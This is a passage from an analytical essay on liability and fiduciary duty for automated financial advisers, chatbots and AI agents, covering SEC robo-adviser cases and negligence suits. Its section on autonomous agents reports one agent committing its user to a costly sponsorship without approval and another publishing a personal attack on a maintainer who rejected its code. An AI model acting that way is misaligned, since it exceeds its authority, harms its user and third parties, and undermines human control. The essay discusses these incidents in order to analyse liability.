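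Both sides argue mostly from forecasts. The FCA could provide evidence, because it has firms in AI Live Testing and has already detected the industry-wide failings that Law360 reported. If it published how often each kind of failing occurred, and whether a person had approved the action, anyone could check whether problems begin at the point given in Mills's table. Reports from consumer advisers suggest that they begin earlier, when a customer asks a question and believes the answer.

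## Fiduciary duty and automated advisers

The United States was penalising companies over automated financial advice more than four years before Britain's Consumer Duty took effect. Robo-advisers ask customers a few questions online and use software to choose and manage investments for them. Under American law, they owe those customers the same fiduciary duty as a human investment adviser. Their software is far more predictable than a chatbot, so the cases against them test the duty under fairly easy conditions.

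The US Supreme Court recognised investment advisers' fiduciary duty in 1963, in a case about the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, divides it into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires advisers to give advice that suits the client's circumstances. The duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests first, but they can usually satisfy it by disclosing a conflict of interest clearly enough for the client to give informed consent.

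Most of the cases rely on two provisions. Section 206(2) of the Act prohibits conduct that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on a client. Despite that wording, the SEC has to prove only negligence. A separate rule requires advisers to adopt and follow written procedures reasonably designed to prevent violations.

### What the SEC has penalised

Wealthfront, which managed over $11 billion, offered tax-loss harvesting, in which its software sold investments that had fallen in value so that clients could use the losses to reduce their tax. Clients can't use such a loss straight away if they buy the same investment, or a nearly identical one, within 30 days. For more than three years Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid these "wash sales", but it had not programmed the software to do so. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018),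 at least 31 per cent of the accounts using the service had wash sales, though these made up only about 2.3 per cent of the losses harvested. The SEC only had to compare what Wealthfront told clients with what its software did, not decide whether any client had received bad advice.

Other firms made cruder claims. On the day of the Wealthfront settlement, the SEC (2018) also penalised Hedgeable, which had advertised returns from fewer than 4 per cent of its client accounts, all chosen from the better performers. The SEC (2022) found that Wahed Invest had advertised its own funds before it had any, and had promised to rebalance accounts but did not. In March 2024 the SEC imposed penalties totalling $400,000 on Delphia and Global Predictions, also advisers, for false claims about their use of AI.

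Betterment's case is the most relevant to AI systems that change after launch. Its tax-loss service performed worse than clients had reason to expect because Betterment had changed how often the software scanned accounts, built in a constraint that affected some clients, and made two coding errors. The SEC (2023) found that more than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits, or roughly $160 each. Betterment paid $9 million, which went to the affected clients. The SEC's main charge was that Betterment had described the service inaccurately, although the clients' losses came partly from faulty software. The SEC also found that Betterment had breached its fiduciary duty by changing its contracts without advance notice.

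The conflict cases mostly concern products that looked free. A robo-adviser that charges no fee can keep part of each account in cash and profit from the interest. If a share *c* of the account is in cash, and the firm's group earns *s* more on that cash than it pays the client, the group's annual income from an account of value *A* is

$$R = A \times c \times s$$

If a $10,000 account holds 30 per cent in cash and the gap is 2 percentage points (an illustrative figure), the group earns $60 a year. Raising the cash share to 40 per cent adds $20 a year. An examiner can see that incentive without knowing how much cash the client ought to hold.

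Charles Schwab told its robo-adviser clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash they held. Its own analyses showed that, under most market conditions, the cash would lower their returns without lowering their risk. The SEC's enforcement director said in *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) that the amount of cash was really based on how much money the company wanted to make. Three Schwab subsidiaries paid about $52 million in profits and interest, plus a $135 million penalty.

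Similarly, from September 2019 Ally Invest put 30 per cent of each "cash-enhanced" account in cash, partly to replace the advisory fee it had given up, but presented the cash to clients as a buffer against risk. Ally made this account its default for three years and marketed it partly to novices. The SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026) imposed a penalty of $500,000, or about $6 for each of the firm's roughly 80,000 clients. By then Ally had updated its brochure to disclose the conflict. The SEC did not order it to hold less cash, so Ally could offer future clients the same portfolio with the conflict disclosed.

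| Firm | Year | Main conduct | Procedures also at fault | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront | 2018 | False claim about monitoring | Yes | $250,000 |
| Hedgeable | 2018 | Misleading performance figures | Yes | $80,000 |
| SoFi Wealth | 2021 | Undisclosed preference for its parent's funds | Yes | $300,000 |
| Wahed Invest | 2022 | Non-existent funds, undisclosed conflict | Yes | $300,000 |
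| Schwab | 2022 | Misleading account of cash holdings | Yes | $187 million |
| Betterment | 2023 | Undisclosed software changes and faults | Yes | $9 million |
| Ally Invest | 2026 | Undisclosed conflict over cash holdings | No | $500,000 |

All seven firms settled without admitting or denying the findings. Each case involved a misleading statement or an undisclosed conflict of interest, and none depended on whether a particular recommendation suited the client.

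### Two cases that came closer to care

In April 2019, SoFi Wealth sold other companies' funds from about 20,000 client accounts and bought two new funds sponsored by its parent. The SEC (2021) objected mainly to the undisclosed conflict, but also found that SoFi had not considered the tax consequences, which affected many of these clients. That failure concerns care more than loyalty, because a careful adviser would have checked the tax consequences no matter who sponsored the new funds. Even here, the SEC was judging one decision applied to thousands of accounts, and it could prove the fault by showing that nobody had analysed the tax consequences.

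Two Sigma manages funds with computer models, though it is not a robo-adviser for the public. The SEC (2025) found that it had breached its fiduciary duty by failing to deal reasonably with known weaknesses in its models. Employees at the firm had recognised the weaknesses by March 2019, but it did not fix them until August 2023. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to $90 million in penalties. The SEC also accused a former employee, Jian Wu, of manipulating the models to increase his pay (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025).

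So the SEC can win a large settlement over careless management of an automated system. In the Two Sigma case, it didn't have to say what the models should have bought, because the firm had known about their weaknesses for years and hadn't fixed them. Such evidence would be much harder to find against a firm that had never looked for weaknesses.

### Why the quality of advice rarely comes up

The SEC can show that an adviser misdescribed its software by comparing the description with the code, and it can show a conflict of interest by tracing payments. But to show that holding 30 per cent in cash was wrong for one client, it would need evidence about her savings, plans and tolerance for risk, and the firm could produce an expert to defend the figure. The SEC would have to repeat this for each client.

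A more favourable explanation is also possible. Many robo-advisers put clients into low-cost, diversified funds, so there may be few very poor recommendations to find. How cases begin also matters, because several started with routine examinations, in which staff compare a firm's documents with its practice and so tend to find mismatches. There are too few settlements to tell these explanations apart.

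The SEC's current leadership relies even more heavily on disclosure. *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty*, by the law firm Stradley Ronon, reports that all but one of the fiduciary cases brought under the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, rest on the duty to disclose conflicts. It adds that the SEC made no finding that Ally's clients had lost money. Procedures may now matter less. According to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Mid-Year Update* (2025), the SEC dropped some cases about weak controls where it had not alleged fraud. The Ally case also includes no charge over procedures, though one case is too few to confirm a trend.

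Clients have found it hard to get a court to examine the advice itself. The Advisers Act gives them no right to sue for damages, so Schwab's clients brought a class action under state law. They alleged that the excess cash had cost investors up to $500 million in market gains, according to InvestmentNews' *Judge tosses class-action complaint against Schwab robo-adviser* (2022). A federal statute bars most large class actions under state law that allege deception in connection with trading securities. The clients argued that their complaint was about how Schwab handled their money and did not depend on deception. In *Lauren Barbiero v. Charles Schwab Investment Advisory, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled that deception was the essence of the claim and upheld the lower court's dismissal, so no court decided whether Schwab's portfolios held too much cash.

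The settlements also leave the duty of care vague. A settled order contains the SEC's findings, but no judge has tested them, and Stradley Ronon observes that such orders usually include little explanation of why the omitted information mattered. A firm building an advice chatbot can learn from these orders that it must describe the chatbot accurately, but they offer almost no help in deciding how often the chatbot may be wrong.

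### The abandoned rule on predictive analytics

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have gone beyond disclosure, because it was concerned about software that learns how to influence investors. Suppose a trading app earns money on each trade and learns that a notification with falling confetti makes one customer trade twice as often. The customer may never realise that this is why she sees the confetti, and a paragraph about conflicts of interest in a brochure won't help her much when the notification appears.

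The proposal would have required brokers and advisers to examine any software they used in dealing with investors if it predicted or guided investors' behaviour. If the software took the firm's interest into account, the firm would have had to determine whether this put its interest ahead of the investor's. If so, it would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, and disclosing the conflict to the investor would not have been enough. The firm would also have had to test the software and keep records.

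The firm behind the trading app could have complied by no longer optimizing the software for trading volume. The SEC would not have needed to decide whether any of the customer's trades were wise.

The proposal defined the technology so broadly that critics thought even an ordinary spreadsheet could qualify. Firms said they would have to examine thousands of harmless tools and might give up useful ones to avoid the expense. Two of the five commissioners voted against the proposal. Opponents also argued that it abandoned the long-standing principle that an informed client may accept a conflict of interest, and that existing duties already covered real abuses.

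The SEC also intended the rule to cover opaque models, which posed a harder problem because a firm that can't tell which factors drive a model's output may be unable to show that its own profit isn't one of them. Supporters could argue that such a firm shouldn't use the model to influence people's savings. Firms could answer that the same reasoning would keep most modern AI out of finance, including systems that treat customers better than human salespeople do.

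The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. The withdrawal shows that the rule was politically and practically difficult, but it never took effect, so there is no evidence on whether it would have worked. A narrower version could have applied only to software that deals directly with customers, and only where the firm has a measurable financial incentive to steer them.

### Australia's seven steps

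Australia, by contrast, attached a detailed safe harbour to a broad duty. Since 2013, anyone giving personal financial advice to retail clients has had to act in the clients' best interests. When the advice comes from a computer program, the law treats the company offering the advice as the adviser, so the company owes the duty even if no human took part.

An adviser who can prove seven steps has met the duty. In outline, the adviser must:

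- identify the client's objectives, financial situation and needs, as the client has described them;
- identify what advice the client wants and which circumstances bear on it;
- make reasonable inquiries if the information looks incomplete or wrong;
- decline to advise without the necessary expertise;
- investigate suitable products, where a product recommendation is reasonable;
- base all judgements on the client's circumstances;
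- take any other step that would reasonably count as being in the client's best interests.

The last step reopened the question that the first six were supposed to settle, so advisers bore much of the expense of a checklist but still couldn't be certain that they had complied.

In 2018 Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, published a review of advice from the country's five largest banking and advice groups. In 75 per cent of the files it examined, the adviser had not shown compliance with the best-interests duty. Yet the regulator thought only 10 per cent of the advice was likely to leave the client significantly worse off. Some of the other clients may have suffered smaller losses, but the gap suggests that many of the failures were in record-keeping rather than in the advice itself.

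The Quality of Advice Review, led by the lawyer Michelle Levy and published in 2023, concluded that the law put too much emphasis on how advisers produced advice and too little on its quality. The safe-harbour steps had encouraged advisers to gather information and write long documents to protect themselves, which made advice more expensive without making it much more useful to clients. Levy recommended a duty to give "good advice", which would also cover banks and digital tools, and, for professional advisers, a true best-interests duty without the safe-harbour steps. The government later announced plans to remove the steps.

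Her criticism applies more strongly to AI. A human adviser who completes seven steps has at least spent some time on the client. The bank's assistant could go through all seven in every conversation and produce a perfect record in seconds, including a fluent explanation of how it had considered each of the customer's needs, even if it had not. Records that take no effort to produce are poor evidence of care.

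The Australian regulator also gathered evidence that took much less work to collect. Only 21 per cent of the products on the five groups' approved lists were their own, but 68 per cent of their clients' money was in those products. That difference doesn't prove disloyalty, because some of the in-house products may have been better, but the regulator could use it to decide where to look without judging any client's file.

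### Proposals to extend loyalty to AI

Investment advisers already have a fiduciary duty, but most companies that offer chatbots do not. Several scholars want to extend the duty to them. Suppose a pension provider pays the imaginary bank £200 for every transfer its assistant arranges. The customer wants the best pension for her, the bank wants the £200, and the provider, in effect an advertiser, wants the transfer. After the motor finance ruling, an English court would not find that the bank owed her a duty of loyalty just because it took a hidden commission.

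In 2016 the American law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries", which would owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. His reason was that users have to trust these companies with personal information and can't check how the companies use it. Balkin kept these duties narrower than a doctor's. A company could still sell advertising, but it could not use what it knew about people to betray their trust. The bank could therefore probably show the provider's advertisement, but not time it for a moment when its data showed that the customer was too anxious to compare prices.

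Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and the law professor David Pozen argued in 2019 that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, so a duty to users would divide their loyalties. They also thought that a company whose income depends on tracking people and selling their attention can't be loyal to them in any meaningful sense. They argued that this business model would have to end if lawmakers took the duty seriously, and that a duty weak enough to let it continue might draw attention away from stronger remedies, such as breaking up dominant companies.

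Balkin's reply to the first argument is persuasive. Directors may pursue profit only within the law, and a duty to users would be part of the law. The argument about business models is harder to answer, and the robo-adviser cases support it. Ally gave up its fee and earned money from clients' cash instead. It could legally continue this arrangement provided that it explained it, although it had designed the product partly for novices, who are probably the least likely to understand the explanation.

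Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use agency law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent. They advise against treating software as a human agent who responds to penalties. Some controls can sit outside the model. For example, an online shop's server can reject an order for a thousand pizzas, regardless of why the customer's AI agent placed it. But Desai and Riedl find that computer science has no equivalent of the duties about loyalty and conflicts of interest, and argue that developers should add these duties to alignment, the training that makes a model follow human goals and values.

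This proposal concerns what developers should build, so it doesn't by itself give the customer anyone new to sue. The £200 is also a problem for it. Desai and Riedl want agents to serve individual users as well as wider communities, but the bank chooses the model and writes its standing instructions. OpenAI's published guide to its models' behaviour has generally ranked the instructions of the business deploying a model above those of its users, within limits. A model can't be fully loyal to the customer while following a bank's instruction to favour the provider. Somebody has to decide which instructions the model should refuse, and the bank has a reason to prefer one that refuses few.

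Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, puts the duty on the companies that design and deploy conversational agents. Balkin bases the duty on the power that information gives a company, but Erickson argues that a company that designs software to behave like an understanding adviser should accept an adviser's responsibilities. The agent would have to disclose any conflict of interest that would make a reasonable person consider it compromised. If a lender had funded the platform, for example, the agent would say so when a user asked about loans. If the conflict were serious enough, the agent could decline to answer and explain why. The company could still try to keep users engaged, but only where this did not harm them.

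Under this proposal the bank's assistant would at least have to mention the £200 in the conversation. That is much better than disclosing it in a brochure, but the customer still can't tell how far the payment affected the recommendation. Because the duty depends on a human manner, the bank could also avoid it by giving the assistant a flat, mechanical style, and keep the commission. Customers might trust the assistant just as much, because they believe machines are neutral.

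An agent that is loyal to its users can also become overbearing. In Erickson's example, a user asks for the best vape. A strict fiduciary might refuse because vaping is unhealthy, but Erickson would have the agent provide information, warn of the risks, and refuse only egregious requests. Where to draw that line depends on how severe and likely the harm is and whom it affects, which are questions of care that are no easier to answer if the agent is called a fiduciary.

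### Whether loyalty is easier to enforce than care

Loyalty is easier to enforce when people have built the conflict of interest into the system. The bank's contract with the pension provider mentions the £200. The bank also has on file its instructions to the assistant, the targets it trained the assistant to meet and the bonuses of the team in charge. An investigator can examine all of these without reading a million conversations or deciding which pension was best for anyone.

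The investigator can also test the assistant's behaviour. Suppose the bank runs 1,000 sample customers through it twice, changing only whether the provider pays commission. If the assistant recommends the provider to 400 customers without commission and 460 with it, the bank has to explain the extra 60. Researchers use similar comparisons to study whether sponsors can steer a model's recommendations. The test works on unpredictable systems because it compares overall rates, so individual answers can vary between runs.

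This advantage shrinks when nobody wrote the conflict down. If the bank trains its assistant on records of past sales, the assistant may learn to favour the products that its best-paid salespeople used to push. Switching off today's commission won't remove that bias, so the test will miss it. The developer may also have interests that the bank doesn't know about. Investigators would then have to compare the assistant's recommendations with what customers needed, and would again face the difficulty of judging care.

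The duty of loyalty is also less powerful than it looks from the American record. It is easy to prove that a firm failed to disclose a conflict, but the remedy is often just disclosure. A regulator that wants customers to get better recommendations has to remove the incentive behind the conflict, as the SEC's abandoned proposal would have done in some cases. A plain rule can sometimes do this with less effort than a broad duty. Australia banned many commissions on financial advice in the same reforms that created its best-interests duty, and inspectors can check a firm's accounts for banned payments.

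Most importantly, the duty of loyalty doesn't cover honest mistakes. The coding errors at Betterment cost clients money, although the firm had nothing to gain from them. Similarly, the bank's assistant could pass every test of its incentives and still fail to mention the tax when a 58-year-old asks about cashing in her pension, which could cost her thousands of pounds.

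## Negligence claims about chatbots and agents in court

Negligence law covers honest mistakes, so the pension customer can claim even though the bank gained nothing when its assistant left out the tax. She has to prove duty, breach, causation and a foreseeable loss. The assistant's unpredictability matters greatly to some of these points and hardly at all to others.

Whether anyone could have predicted an AI assistant's words hardly matters to whether the bank using it owes customers a duty of care. English courts are wary of claims that careless words cost somebody money, and since 1963 they have generally required the speaker to have taken responsibility for the information. A bank that invites customers to ask the assistant about their own pensions will find it hard to deny that it took responsibility for the answers. It may add a notice that the assistant doesn't give advice, but a court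 can disregard the notice if it is unfair.

### Judging care from a wrong answer

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but Air Canada did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, applied for a partial refund and didn't get one.

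In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over an answer from its website chatbot. The tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. It accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason for a customer to trust one part of the website more than another. It also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, calling it "remarkable". Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

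The decision contains little analysis of breach. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about what kind of chatbot it used, and the tribunal inferred a lack of care from little more than the wrong answer. If courts always reasoned this way, negligence law would come close to making firms guarantee their chatbots' accuracy. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. It is useful authority against a firm that blames its chatbot, but it gives very little guidance on how careful the firm has to be.

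*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) describes a defamation suit that Mark Walters brought against OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial and would not treat the false statement as proof of carelessness. Its reasons included that Walters had not shown what a careful developer would have done differently, and that OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them.

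The difference may be what each company could have checked. Air Canada had one refund policy and could have tested whether its chatbot described it correctly, whereas OpenAI could not have checked what ChatGPT would write about every person. The missing tax warning is more like Air Canada's mistake, because the bank knows customers will ask about cashing in a pension and knows what the answer should include.

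### The kind of harm and the exact sentence

A claimant only has to show that the kind of harm was foreseeable, as with the Law Commission's cleaning robot, so it is usually a weak defence for a company to argue that nobody could have predicted the particular sentence its model wrote. The House of Lords applied the same rule to an accident in 1958, when Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a canvas shelter, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while two boys were exploring, and the explosion left one of them with severe burns. Hardly anyone would have predicted an explosion, but the court held that burns were an obvious danger of leaving lamps where children could play with them.

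The defence sometimes works, because courts can describe a kind of harm broadly or narrowly. Soon after the Edinburgh case, the Court of Appeal rejected a claim by a worker injured after a lid slipped into a vat of molten chemicals. A splash was foreseeable, but the lid caused an eruption a minute or two later, which the court treated as a different kind of accident.

The pension customer's harm is naturally described as "financial loss from an incomplete answer about pensions", which the bank could easily have foreseen. Cases are harder when the harm comes through another person's crime. A widow is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone.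 This is a much better defence than arguing that a chatbot's exact words were unpredictable, because courts have long been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's deliberate violence. It would be weaker if the gunman's messages had made his plans clear.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a suggestion that courts should treat AI failures as foreseeable in general, even when no one could foresee the specific failure. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty but points out that it doesn't divide the blame among the user, the deployer and the developer, who could all have foreseen that an AI system might go wrong.

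### How much a reasonable company spends

Most of the argument about an AI system will concern breach. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, expressed breach as a comparison of costs. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. For a service with many users, this becomes

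$$B < (P_0 - P_1) \times N \times L$$

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P*₀ and *P*₁ are each user's risk of harm without and with it, *N* is the number of users and *L* is the loss from each harm.

In an invented example, a safeguard costs £5 million and would cut serious harms among a million users from 100 to 20. If each harm costs £200,000, preventing 80 of them would save £16 million, so omitting the safeguard is negligent.

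That result depends on a probability that perhaps nobody knows. Suppose the safeguard still prevents four harms in five, but only 30 users would have come to harm without it. It then prevents 24 harms worth £4.8 million, which is less than it costs, so omitting it is reasonable. The conclusion therefore depends on whether each user's risk is 1 in 10,000 or about 1 in 33,000. A trial with 10,000 users would hardly settle which risk is correct, because it would record no serious harm 37 per cent of the time at the higher risk and 74 per cent of the time at the lower one.

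Once a million people are using the service, the company can easily tell 100 harms from 30, provided that it hears about them. It could therefore be careful at launch and negligent a year later with the same system. It can't avoid liability by refusing to look for harms, because the law judges it by what a reasonable company would have found out.

The parties could also dispute the safeguard's cost. In the first illustration, the safeguard saves £11 million more than it costs, or £11 per user. If it makes the assistant refuse so many harmless questions that the average user loses £12 worth of help, leaving it out is reasonable. English courts weigh likelihood, severity and cost without multiplying them, but they still need some idea of each.

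A company may also argue that none of its competitors uses the safeguard. Hand rejected that argument in 1932 in *The T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs without working radio receivers lost the barges they were towing in a storm that their crews would have avoided if they had heard the weather forecasts. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that going without a radio was common practice, but a radio cost so little compared with the cargo that the tugs' owner was still in breach. Courts can treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care and still find that a whole industry has been careless.

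The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, make a similar argument against OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the allegation that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If the parents prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to say that the safeguard was unavailable. In the tug case, everyone knew what a radio did, but the parents would still have to show that the safeguard works for self-harm, where a blunt block might cut off someone who needs help.

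Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the American standards agency NIST, can already count in court as evidence of reasonable practice. It would probably help claimants most against companies that ignored it. A company that followed the guidance fully could still lose if it had left out an inexpensive and useful precaution.

### Whether care would have made a difference

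A claimant who proves that the company was careless must also show that she would probably have escaped the harm if it had been careful, which can be impossible when the system's behaviour is unpredictable. In the first illustration, the safeguard prevents 80 of 100 harms. If nothing distinguishes one victim from another, each can show an 80 per cent chance that the safeguard would have protected her, which is enough to meet this requirement.

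Suppose the safeguard cuts the harms only from 100 to 60. It would prevent £8 million of harm and cost £5 million, so leaving it out is still negligent. But each victim can show only a 40 per cent chance that it would have protected her, so all 100 claims may fail, even though the company's carelessness harmed 40 people. A safeguard has to prevent more than half of the harms before any victim can win on statistics alone. The House of Lords applied the same reasoning in 2005 to the claim of a patient whose doctor had carelessly delayed his cancer diagnosis. The delay had cut his chance of a cure from 42 to 25 per cent, and he lost because he would probably not have been cured even with a prompt diagnosis.

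Software offers a way round this that a human adviser doesn't. An expert could use the logged conversation to put the customer's question to the bank's assistant 1,000 times without the safeguard and 1,000 times with it. If the assistant failed to mention the tax 300 times without the safeguard and 30 times with it, the safeguard would probably have prevented about 90 per cent of such omissions. But the expert needs the same model with the same settings, and the developer may have withdrawn that model years before the trial. The customer also has to prove that she would have kept her pension if she had known about the tax, and rerunning the assistant can't prove that.

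### What the cases have decided so far

Most of the well-known cases about chatbots concern suicide or violence, and hardly any has produced a finding on negligence.

| Case | Latest reported stage | Finding on negligence |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Final decision, February 2024 | Airline negligent |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Judgment without trial, May 2025 | Negligence not shown |
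| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Settlement agreed, January 2026 | None |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Coordinated with similar suits, 2026 | None |
| Federal murder-suicide case against OpenAI | Allowed to proceed, April 2026 | None |
| Florida State University shooting | Arguments over dismissal, autumn 2026 | None |
| Suits by eight state attorneys general | Complaints, October 2026 | None |

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including negligence. According to *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), lawyers paid attention because American courts had usually treated software as information or a service, so claimants had to trace the harm to a specific human error. Courts now increasingly examine a chatbot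 as a designed product with foreseeable uses, which lets a claimant challenge the design without explaining why the chatbot produced a particular sentence. But a judge deciding whether claims can proceed assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company had been careless.

Raine's parents filed their suit in August 2025, alleging wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The following January, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 similar suits, including theirs, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By July there were about two dozen. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could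 last for years. The growing number of suits shows that lawyers think the claims are worth bringing, but not whether OpenAI was negligent.

Interim rulings are easy to overinterpret. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case about a man who killed his mother and then himself. The ruling concerned the overlap with cases in the state courts, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The same month, Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported an order that OpenAI keep a man's account locked until a further hearing. A judge can make such an order to prevent harm without deciding that anyone was at fault.

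Eight state attorneys general have chosen an easier route than negligence in suing OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and that the harms they list include poor tax advice. Like the SEC in its robo-adviser cases, the attorneys general can compare what a company told the public with what it knew, and may never have to say how safe a chatbot ought to be.

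### When the system acts by itself

An agent can do harm without anyone reading its output first. Yao describes a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. In another incident, a software maintainer rejected an agent's code, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. Both accounts come from press or blog reports and have not been tested in court.

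A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a complete defence. This matches the Canadian tribunal's reasoning about Air Canada's chatbot, but leaves open how the developer, deployer and user should share liability. Courts may also get to consider how agents are tested, as Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa's complaint includes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of its autonomous agents.

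Breach may be easier to prove against an agent's maker than against a chatbot's. A spending limit would have stopped the Davos sponsorship whatever the agent's reasons for agreeing, and it costs very little to build. Unpredictability helps the claimant, because the less a company can predict what its agent will do, the more obvious the need for a limit.

### Winning against a company that can't pay

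Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that cites high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The lawsuits alone do not explain the bankruptcy, because the business was also very expensive to run. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million.

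Law360 reports that the company planned to auction its assets, with a $20 million bid from Disney as the starting point. At that price, the sale would raise less than 40 cents for each dollar of debt, before bankruptcy costs and any new damages. Secured lenders are normally paid first, and a buyer in such a sale can usually take the business without its old liabilities. A family that proved negligence next year might therefore collect only a fraction of its award, unless an insurer or another defendant could pay. Garcia, for example, had also sued Google, which has far more money.

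The prospect of bankruptcy weakens a company's incentive to meet its duty of care. Suppose the company in the first illustration has assets of only £3 million. The safeguard would cost £5 million, more than the company has, while claims could cost its owners no more than £3 million. Leaving out the safeguard is therefore cheaper for the owners, even though it costs users £16 million.

### Proposed standards of care for AI

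Ayres and Balkin note that much of the law depends on intention, which they think AI systems lack. If liability required intention, companies could escape it by using software in place of people. They would apply objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would do. Companies would be liable for careless design, training, supervision and hosting, and nobody could obtain a lower duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent. A bank whose AI assistant did a fiduciary's work would owe a fiduciary's care. In defamation cases, they would compare a language model to a defective product, and a warning to users would not excuse a careless design. They would ask whether the designers had chosen training data carefully, tested and filtered the model's output, and kept the model up to date.

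Gervais and Nay object that legal intent was never simply a fact about someone's mind, since courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to corporations. They argue that courts could also attribute it to AI-generated conduct where that served a legal purpose. The disagreement is limited, because Ayres and Balkin themselves would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. A more serious difficulty is that their approach needs a person or company to hold to the standard. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through people whom the law can find and question, whereas an AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human behind it. The operator of the agent that attacked the software maintainer came forward, but another operator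 might stay hidden. A regulated bank can't stay hidden, so the objection matters much less for the pension assistant.

Kolt uses the American restatement of agency law as a guide for new rules, since an AI agent isn't legally an agent. The restatement expects an agent to show the care, competence and diligence normal among agents in similar circumstances, and more if the agent has special skills. An assistant built for pensions would therefore have to meet a higher standard than a general-purpose one answering the same question. Kolt acknowledges that large developers might avoid building specialised agents to escape the higher standard, and leave the work to smaller companies whose products are less safe. The bank could also describe its pension assistant as a general helper. And if "normal" means what other AI agents do, the standard would treat common practice as sufficient care, which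 is the mistake that *The T.J. Hooper* corrected. If every bank's assistant left out the tax once in 200 answers, that error rate would count as normal.

Kolt also doubts whether liability should stop at foreseeable harm when agents are so unpredictable. Removing that limit would help victims of novel failures, but it would make companies pay for harms they had no reason to guard against.

Yao's "Reasonable Agent Standard" avoids judging outputs at all. It asks whether the developer built four things into the system:

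- Confirmation: before any high-risk step, such as a large payment, the agent describes what it is about to do and waits for approval.
- Openness about uncertainty: the interface gives sources and signs of doubt when someone may rely on a recommendation.
- Regular checks: during long tasks, the agent verifies that it is still pursuing what the user wanted.
- Logging: the company keeps tamper-evident records of instructions, actions and approvals.

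A court could check for these features by examining the code, the screens and the logs, without deciding whether a particular output was reasonable. The standard suits the Davos case because a confirmation request would have given the man a chance to refuse the sponsorship. Yao admits that nobody has tested whether the features work. People may get used to approving requests without reading them, and the company most likely to face a claim also controls the logs. Yao would address the second problem by letting courts draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing or incomplete.

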